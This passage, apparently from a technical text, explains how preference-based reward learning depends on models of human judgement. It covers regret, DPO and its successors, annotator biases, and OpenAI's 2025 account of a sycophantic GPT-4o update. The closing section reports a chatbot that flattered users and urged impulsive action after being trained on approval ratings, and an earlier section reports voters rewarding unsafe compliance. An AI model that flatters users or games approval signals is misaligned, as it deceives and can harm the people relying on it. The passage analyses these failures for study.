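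Modelling people more accurately didn't solve the problem either. A mixture of the two models predicted the teachers' actions much better than either model alone, yet the pedagogic robot was no more accurate when it used the mixture. Milli and Dragan prove that a model can be better at predicting behaviour from rewards and worse at inferring rewards from behaviour. So although regret predicted people's preferences in the delivery game better than partial return did, that alone didn't guarantee a better learned reward, and the resulting policies had to be compared separately.

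The experiment used demonstrations in small grids, so its exact result may not hold for button presses or preferences, but the logic of the proof still applies to them. For example, a learner that treats every silence as deliberate will draw a strong conclusion even when the teacher has only looked away.

### Ranking the errors

If small mistakes about people always led to large mistakes about their goals, learning from feedback would be hopeless. Research on demonstrations gives a mixed answer. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that when actions can vary continuously, a person who differs very slightly from the assumed model can cause an arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward. However, their proof constructs a person who departs from the model at exactly the actions the learner saw. For more natural behaviour,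 they prove that the expected error is limited:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\tilde\theta - \theta^*\rVert^2 \le \frac{2}{c}\,D$$

Here $\theta^*$ and $\tilde\theta$ are the numbers that define the true and the inferred reward, and $D$ measures how far the person's behaviour is from the model on average. The constant $c$ comes from a condition on behaviour, which is roughly that if raising the reward for something makes a person less likely to choose an action, raising that reward further can't make the action more likely again. In their experiments with simulated and real people, small errors in the model led to small errors in the reward. However, Skalse and Abate (2024) conclude in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that very mild errors in the model can produce very large errors in the reward.

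The size of the error in the reward does not reliably predict the damage, though. In cells 2 to 4 of the corridor, the exact advantages differ from the true reward by 1 at every step, and multiplying them by ten would make the difference much larger, but neither error changes what the learner does. Adding 1.5 to the advantages is a small change in comparison, but it stops the learner from ever finishing. It is more useful to ask whether a misreading changes the best policy and whether more data would correct it.

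Using exact advantages as rewards is harmless if the annotator's beliefs are true and the learner can carry out the best policy. A constant error is also harmless if the learner can't influence the task's length, because every policy then gains or loses the same amount.

Some misreadings mainly increase the amount of data a learner needs. A learner that assumes people judge by bootstrapped return, when they actually add up rewards, will still find the right goal but needs more comparisons. Tung and colleagues found that their learner also needed more data when it allowed for an attitude to risk that the annotators didn't have. A learner that takes a teacher literally also mainly wastes information, at least in the grass example.

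Some errors change the learner's objective in ways that more data of the same kind can't correct. This happens when equal-length comparisons leave a constant undetermined, when advantages are based on false beliefs, when the learner takes values for rewards, or when it assumes people judge by advantage but they actually add up rewards. Taking a literal person for a teacher can have the same effect, since it can make the learner certain of the wrong goal. Confusing value with reward is probably the most dangerous of these errors, because a slight confusion can be enough and the resulting behaviour can be the worst available.

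The errors that only increase the amount of data needed tend to come from models that include the annotator's actual way of judging as a special case. Bootstrapped return can represent an annotator who ignores the future, by setting every end value to 0. The advantage model can't represent an annotator who only adds up rewards, and a purely pedagogic model can't represent someone who isn't teaching. An engineer who is unsure how people judge is therefore safer using a model that covers several possibilities than one that assumes the most sophisticated of them, as long as she can collect the extra comparisons.

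## Preference training of language models

Chatbot developers rarely have to choose between preference models, because their usual training method works the same way under several of them. They start with a model that has learned to predict text and fine-tune it on examples of good replies. Annotators then read a prompt with two complete replies and pick the better one. The developers use these choices to fit a reward model, a second network that gives each reply a single score. The chatbot then generates replies to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring replies more likely. A penalty keeps the chatbot close to a reference model, usually the fine-tuned model it started from.

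### Each reply as a task of one step

This method treats every reply as a complete task with a single action, even though a chatbot's user usually reads the reply and writes again. Knox and colleagues point out that this amounts to setting the discount factor to 0, because the algorithm optimizes each reply for its own score without counting the scores of later replies. They found this assumption in the training of ChatGPT and DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow, among others.

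The assumption is hard to justify if the score is a reward. Rewards are supposed to add up over a task, and the developers didn't explain why a chatbot should ignore the later ones. The discount factor can't be inferred from the comparisons either, because each segment is only one step long. It matters because the best way to hold a conversation usually depends on how much later turns count.

Knox and colleagues suggest assuming instead that annotators judge by regret. The fitted function then estimates the optimal advantage, which already takes later turns into account. The right way to use it is to pick the highest-scoring reply, which the existing code already aims to do. Only the interpretation changes, and the developer no longer has to defend a discount factor of 0. Likewise, a learner in the corridor that used the optimal advantages as rewards went right at any discount factor.

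This argument explains how the method could be sound, but it isn't evidence that annotators judge replies by regret. The success of chatbots isn't evidence of this either, because both interpretations describe the same program.

A reply is also a long sequence of tokens, pieces of text that a model produces one at a time. Knox and colleagues treat producing this sequence as a separate problem. In their view, the whole reply is the action because the user responds to all of it, and writing it token by token is a practical way to choose from an enormous number of possible replies. When InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, was trained, every token received a reward of 0 except the last, which received the reward model's score. An advantage could replace that score without any change to the code.

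### Where the readings agree and where they part

For two complete replies to the same prompt, the partial return and regret models predict the same choices because both replies start from the same state, adding a token to a text involves no chance, and the task is assumed to end with the reply.

The last condition fails as soon as the user writes back. Suppose that a user's program doesn't work, and each turn the assistant takes costs 1 until it does. The assistant can guess at a fix, which works 30% of the time, or ask a question, after which its next reply always works. Asking takes two turns, for a return of −2. Guessing takes one turn if the guess works and three if it doesn't, for an average return of −2.4. An annotator who compares the two first replies could score them in several ways:

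| Annotator judges by | Question | Guess | Probability of preferring the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −1 | −1 | 0.50 |
| Optimal advantage | 0 | −0.4 | 0.60 |
| Change in expected return, if the guess worked | 0 | +1 | 0.27 |
| Change in expected return, if the guess failed | 0 | −1 | 0.73 |

The interpretations also differ for unfinished replies. The first half of a mathematical proof may earn nothing, so partial return can't distinguish a promising start from a hopeless one. When agents run programs or search the web, the outcome also depends on chance, because they don't control the results they get back.

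Comparisons between replies to the same prompt also leave a constant unknown for each prompt. If a reward model scores every reply to a health question 5 points too high, no comparison will reveal the error. This is harmless while the chatbot only chooses between replies to the current prompt. But if scores were added up over a conversation, the chatbot could raise its total by steering users towards health questions. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* notes more generally that such terms cancel in one-step tasks but not in tasks that continue.

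A developer might still want a reward function that works over several turns. Knox and colleagues suggest that such a function could generalize better if the environment changed, and that a chatbot could use it to learn from long-term results. If annotators judge by regret, the developer would have to fit the function using a regret-based model of their preferences, and doing the necessary computation for tasks as complex as conversation is itself a research problem.

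### From an advantage to a ratio of probabilities

The penalty for departing from the reference model makes it possible to train without a reward model. Hejna and colleagues gave the learner a bonus for varied choices, which linked the optimal advantage to the logarithm of a probability. When the penalty replaces that bonus, the advantage becomes the logarithm of a ratio of probabilities.

Take one prompt, and let $Q(y)$ be the expected return of sending reply $y$ and then continuing in the best way, with any later penalties included. The chatbot chooses $y$ with probability $\pi(y)$ and the reference model with probability $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$. A number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. The chatbot maximizes

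$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\left[Q(y) - \alpha \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right]$$

The best policy follows in four steps:

1. Define a number $V$ and a candidate policy $\pi^*$ as below. With this $V$, the candidate's probabilities add up to 1.

$$V = \alpha \log \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{Q(y)/\alpha}, \qquad \pi^*(y) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{(Q(y)-V)/\alpha}$$

2. Rearrange the second definition to get $Q(y) = V + \alpha \log \frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$.
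3. Put this into $J(\pi)$. The reference model cancels and leaves

$$J(\pi) = V - \alpha \sum_y \pi(y) \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi^*(y)}$$

4. The remaining sum is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is never negative, and it is zero only if $\pi = \pi^*$. The candidate is therefore the best policy, and $V$ is the value it achieves.

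The optimal advantage is $Q(y) - V$, so the second step gives

$$A^*(y) = \alpha \log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

For example, suppose the reference model assigns equal probability to two replies with expected returns of 2 and 0, and $\alpha = 1$. Then $V$ is about 1.43, and the best policy gives the better reply a probability of 0.88. The advantages are +0.57 and −1.43, which differ by 2, just as the returns do. An advantage can be positive here because $V$ includes the penalty for diverging from the reference model, while $Q(y)$ omits that penalty for the current reply.

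Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, puts this ratio into the choice rule:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \text{logistic}\left(\alpha \log\frac{\pi(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)} - \alpha \log\frac{\pi(y_2)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}\right)$$

The developer adjusts $\pi$ until it predicts the annotators' choices well, and the adjusted $\pi$ is the trained chatbot. The method doesn't need a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Hejna and colleagues report that it can work as well as reinforcement learning in one-step tasks.

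The DPO paper describes the ratio as a reward. In a one-step task, a reply's expected return is its reward, so the reward is the advantage plus $V$. Both replies answer the same prompt, so $V$ cancels and the formula is the same whether the ratio is read as a reward or an advantage. If the replies answered different prompts, $V$ would not cancel, and a developer who assumed that annotators judge by reward would have to estimate $V$.

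### What each method asks of the annotator

Several later methods extend this idea to tasks with more than one step. They differ mainly in their assumption about what future an annotator imagines. In the table, $\mu$ is the policy that produced a recording, and $D$ measures how far $\mu$ would depart from the best policy in later steps, as the expected (possibly discounted) sum of the KL divergences at those steps.

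| Method | Score | What the annotator has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| DPO (2023) | $\alpha \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ for a whole reply | How good the finished reply is |
| Contrastive preference learning (2023) | $\alpha \log \pi$, summed over steps | What the best policy would achieve after each action |
| Policy-labelled preference learning (2025) | $\alpha(\log \pi - D)$, summed over steps | What the best policy would achieve, and what $\mu$ would go on to achieve |
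| RePO (2026) | $\alpha(\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}) - D)$ | The same, with a penalty for leaving the reference model |
| SP3O (2026) | Rewards, plus the action value of the last step under the current policy | How the learner on the screen will carry on |

Hejna and colleagues show that DPO is a special case of their method, contrastive preference learning, in which each segment has one step and both segments start in the same state. The annotator has to know what ideal behaviour would lead to, but needn't know anything about the learner. In the main tests, a program that had mastered the robot-arm tasks supplied this knowledge by calculating each segment's regret. With many comparisons per segment, the method beat those based on reinforcement learning in five of six tasks.

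Hejna and colleagues also tested the method on 100 or 500 comparisons by real people, which Kim and colleagues had used for their Preference Transformer. The scores below are for simulated walking and hopping robots. The "expert" and "replay" data contain recordings of different quality.

| | Learned reward, no history | Preference Transformer | Contrastive preference learning |
|---|---|---|---|
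| Walking, expert data | 99.9 | 110.2 | 109.2 |
| Walking, replay data | 71.6 | 76.6 | 48.3 |
| Hopping, expert data | 88.6 | 86.7 | 109.1 |
| Hopping, replay data | 60.2 | 78.9 | 72.4 |

The mixed results are weak evidence about how people judge. Hejna and colleagues learned that a single person had made the comparisons for the walking robot's replay data by following rules planned in advance, so regret may not describe those comparisons well. They also had so few comparisons that they first trained a network to predict the person's choices and then used its predictions as labels.

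*Policy-labeled Preference Learning* replaces the optimal advantage with a stricter score that also depends on how the learner acts after the step. In the corridor, leaving aside the bonus for variety, a step right from cell 3 has an optimal advantage of 0 whoever takes it. A coin-tossing learner that takes it can expect a return of only −9, against −2 for the best policy, so the new score is the difference, −7. A step left by an expert that then heads straight for the goal scores −2. An annotator who judged by this score would therefore prefer the expert's mistake to the coin-tosser's correct step. The method was developed for data from a mix of good and bad policies, and it performed better than earlier methods on simulated robot tasks.

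People probably don't go that far. In Dandekar and colleagues' driving study, people's beliefs about a car's skill changed their preferences only slightly. The method also requires a record of which policy made each recording. A developer can easily store this when generating the data, but it is often impossible to recover later.

*Regret Minimization Framework* (June 2026), from the same group, adapts this score to language models in a method called regret-based preference optimization (RePO). For a step in the middle of an answer, the first part of the score is the ratio from DPO. The second part, $D$, would require generating many continuations, so RePO uses the rest of the recorded answer as a single sample. A simpler version, RePO_det, also does not use the probabilities of the model that wrote the answer.

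The argument for RePO rests on the psychological claim that people who read an unfinished solution imagine how it will continue and compare it with what the writer could have done instead. The experiments didn't test this claim on people. One training set was synthetic and had about 16,000 pairs of answers from four Qwen models. The other had about 69,000 pairs of solutions to mathematics problems, in which the correct solution always counted as preferred. The table gives some results for a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters. KTO is a rival method that learns from answers marked only as good or bad and, following prospect theory, gives losses extra weight.

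| Test | DPO | KTO | RePO |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 (win rate adjusted for length) | 32.9% | 52.3% | 55.1% |
| Arena-Hard (win rate) | 44.5% | 63.9% | 60.1% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 87.9% | 90.8% | 90.6% |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 56.7% | 67.4% | 65.5% |

RePO clearly beat DPO on these tests, but so did KTO, which doesn't use regret. Beating DPO therefore doesn't show that regret caused RePO's improvement. Language models judged the first two tests, so even those didn't measure what people preferred.

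A further experiment tested whether RePO already favours finished solutions over unfinished ones. The researchers cut off the last 16 to 80 tokens of correct solutions, including the answer, and added pairs in which the full solution beat the shortened one. With 30,000 such pairs, DPO's score on GSM8K rose from 72.6% to 77.7% for a smaller Qwen model, while RePO's barely moved from 80.5%. This fits the idea that RePO doesn't need these extra pairs. However, plain DPO had scored 77.3% with the same model in the main comparison, so how much DPO gained depends on which baseline we use.

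SP3O (August 2026) requires the least from annotators, who need only a rough idea of how the learner they are watching will continue. It also uses probability ratios, but as weights that correct for changes in the policy, not as a score. It inverts the choice rule to calculate how much better one segment is than another. If 88% of evaluators prefer the first segment, its score must be about 2 points higher.

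The method has to balance two sources of error. With segments of $L$ steps and a total of $N$ recorded steps to judge, the error in estimating a policy's value is, with probability $1-\delta$, at most

$$\frac{\sqrt{(L/N)\,\log(2/\delta)}}{1-\gamma} + \nu\,\gamma^{L-1}$$

The first term grows with $L$ because longer segments mean fewer comparisons. The second comes from the evaluators' misjudgement of the future. This error is at most $\nu$ and is discounted more the further ahead it lies. At a discount factor of 0.99, about 96% of the error remains with 5-step segments and 61% with 50-step segments. In a simulated running task, the best segment length did increase with the number of steps the evaluators could see.

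SP3O outperformed the other methods on the longest versions of three simulated robot tasks, for at least one of the segment lengths tested. The simulated evaluators had access to the true rewards and used the actual remainder of each recording as their forecast. They also gave 50 answers about every pair, and collecting that many from people would be expensive.

In a second test, SP3O trained a language model to write less toxic text by comparing single sentences. It consistently did better than a version of DPO and about as well as P3O, an earlier method that compares whole texts. With longer texts, it reduced toxicity sooner than either method. But the labels came from an automatic toxicity detector that scored each sentence without considering what would follow, so the test only supports comparing short pieces of text.

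### What people reward in a reply

Real preference data reflect many factors that none of these formulas include. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) developed a method for finding these factors without deciding in advance what to look for. They converted each reply in a pair into a list of numbers representing its meaning and subtracted one list from the other. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks data down into a few simple features, to express each difference with about four of 32 features. A language model described each feature in words, and a regression that controlled for length estimated how much each feature changed a reply's chance of being preferred.

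They applied the method to seven datasets, leaving out questions with a single correct answer, such as mathematics. The features it found had about two thirds of the predictive power of a trained reward model. Some annotators had written explanations for their choices, and 60% of these matched at least one feature the method found in the pair, compared with 33% for features chosen at random from the remaining ones.

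Preferences often differed between datasets. Users of Reddit and of LMArena, a website where people vote on the answers of competing models, favoured flippant jokes, while annotators of the HH-RLHF dataset marked them down. HH-RLHF's annotators also marked down replies that complied with violent or illegal requests, by 14 percentage points. The strongest preference on LMArena was against refusals, and refusing lowered a reply's chance of winning by 31 points. Movva and colleagues confirmed that many of these refusals were correct responses to toxic requests and that the winning reply often contained unsafe content.

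These votes seem to accurately reflect what the users wanted. They are poor evidence of what a chatbot should do, because a person who asks for something harmful can like a reply that hurts someone else. A better preference model wouldn't solve this problem, since it would only predict the same preferences more accurately.

Movva and colleagues instead reversed the preference in the 1,000 pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, then trained a reward model on the changed data. Accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would give 25%, and results on other subjects didn't detectably change. The standard of safety used in this correction came from the researchers and the test, not from the voters.

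Other preferences could mislead a learner even if the annotators had good reasons for them. In Community Alignment, a dataset of conversations about values, annotators were 34 points less likely to choose replies that stressed sustainability. Movva and colleagues found that sustainability wasn't relevant to most of the prompts. Indifference to the environment is an unlikely explanation, because three quarters of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. A reward model could still learn that people dislike the subject, and then give lower scores to replies about it, even when users had asked about it.

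An average can also hide disagreement among annotators. In the same dataset, replies in paragraphs were 48 points less likely to win than bulleted lists, but the researchers estimate that 18% of the annotators preferred paragraphs. If each reply gets a single score, these annotators' preferences are counted as mistakes.

Movva and colleagues found that in HH-RLHF, replies that gave direct advice were 7 points more likely to win than replies that asked a clarifying question, and replies that expressed uncertainty were 14 points less likely to win. This pattern would appear if annotators judged each reply only by what it achieved immediately, but also if they considered the whole conversation and the questions weren't worth asking. The data can't distinguish these explanations because the study measured which features go with winning replies, not why those replies win.

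To test whether people judge replies by regret or by partial return, researchers would need conversations in which they know how much a question helps, as in the example of the broken program, and people's choices between the possible replies. None of the papers behind the methods above reports such a test. The language preferences used to test RePO and SP3O come from models, correct answers or a toxicity detector, and Hejna and colleagues wrote in 2023 that they knew of no preference dataset for language models that covered several steps. Some of the data that Movva and colleagues analysed include conversations with several turns, but they didn't use them to compare preference models. In these papers, the evidence that people judge by regret comes from games and driving clips, not from human judgements of conversations with a chatbot.

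### Approval and a sycophantic chatbot

In April 2025, an update to the GPT-4o model made ChatGPT noticeably more eager to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI started to withdraw the update three days after completing its release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what went wrong.

OpenAI trains its chatbots on a weighted mixture of reward signals for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like a reply. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The new signal probably increased sycophancy further, because users sometimes favour replies that agree with them.

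OpenAI called this an early assessment. The update also changed how the chatbot used memory and recent data, and the company published no test that removed one change at a time, so we don't know how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed.

The trials before the release are clearer evidence that users can approve of a model's behavior when it doesn't benefit them. OpenAI gave the new version to a small group of users, and the results suggested that they liked it. Some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users' response, which it later called the wrong decision. The users' approval was probably genuine, like that of the customers in Liang and colleagues' simulated shop, who gave good ratings to a chatbot that misled them.

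A thumbs-up is a particularly weak basis for a reward. The user has no other reply to compare it with and usually presses the button before acting on any advice. Reading a thumbs-up as an advantage assumes that she can foresee where the advice will lead. A user who gets enthusiastic support for a bad plan can't foresee that, which may be why she asked. A thumbs-down is easier to interpret, since OpenAI found that it usually means something went wrong. A developer could therefore treat a thumbs-down as a sign of a fault to look for and a thumbs-up as little more than a sign that the user was pleased.

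In its first response, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That would help when bad advice leads to disappointment, but less when a user comes to depend on a chatbot's flattery and stays satisfied. In a later account, OpenAI went further and committed to blocking a release over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even when users in a trial like the new version.
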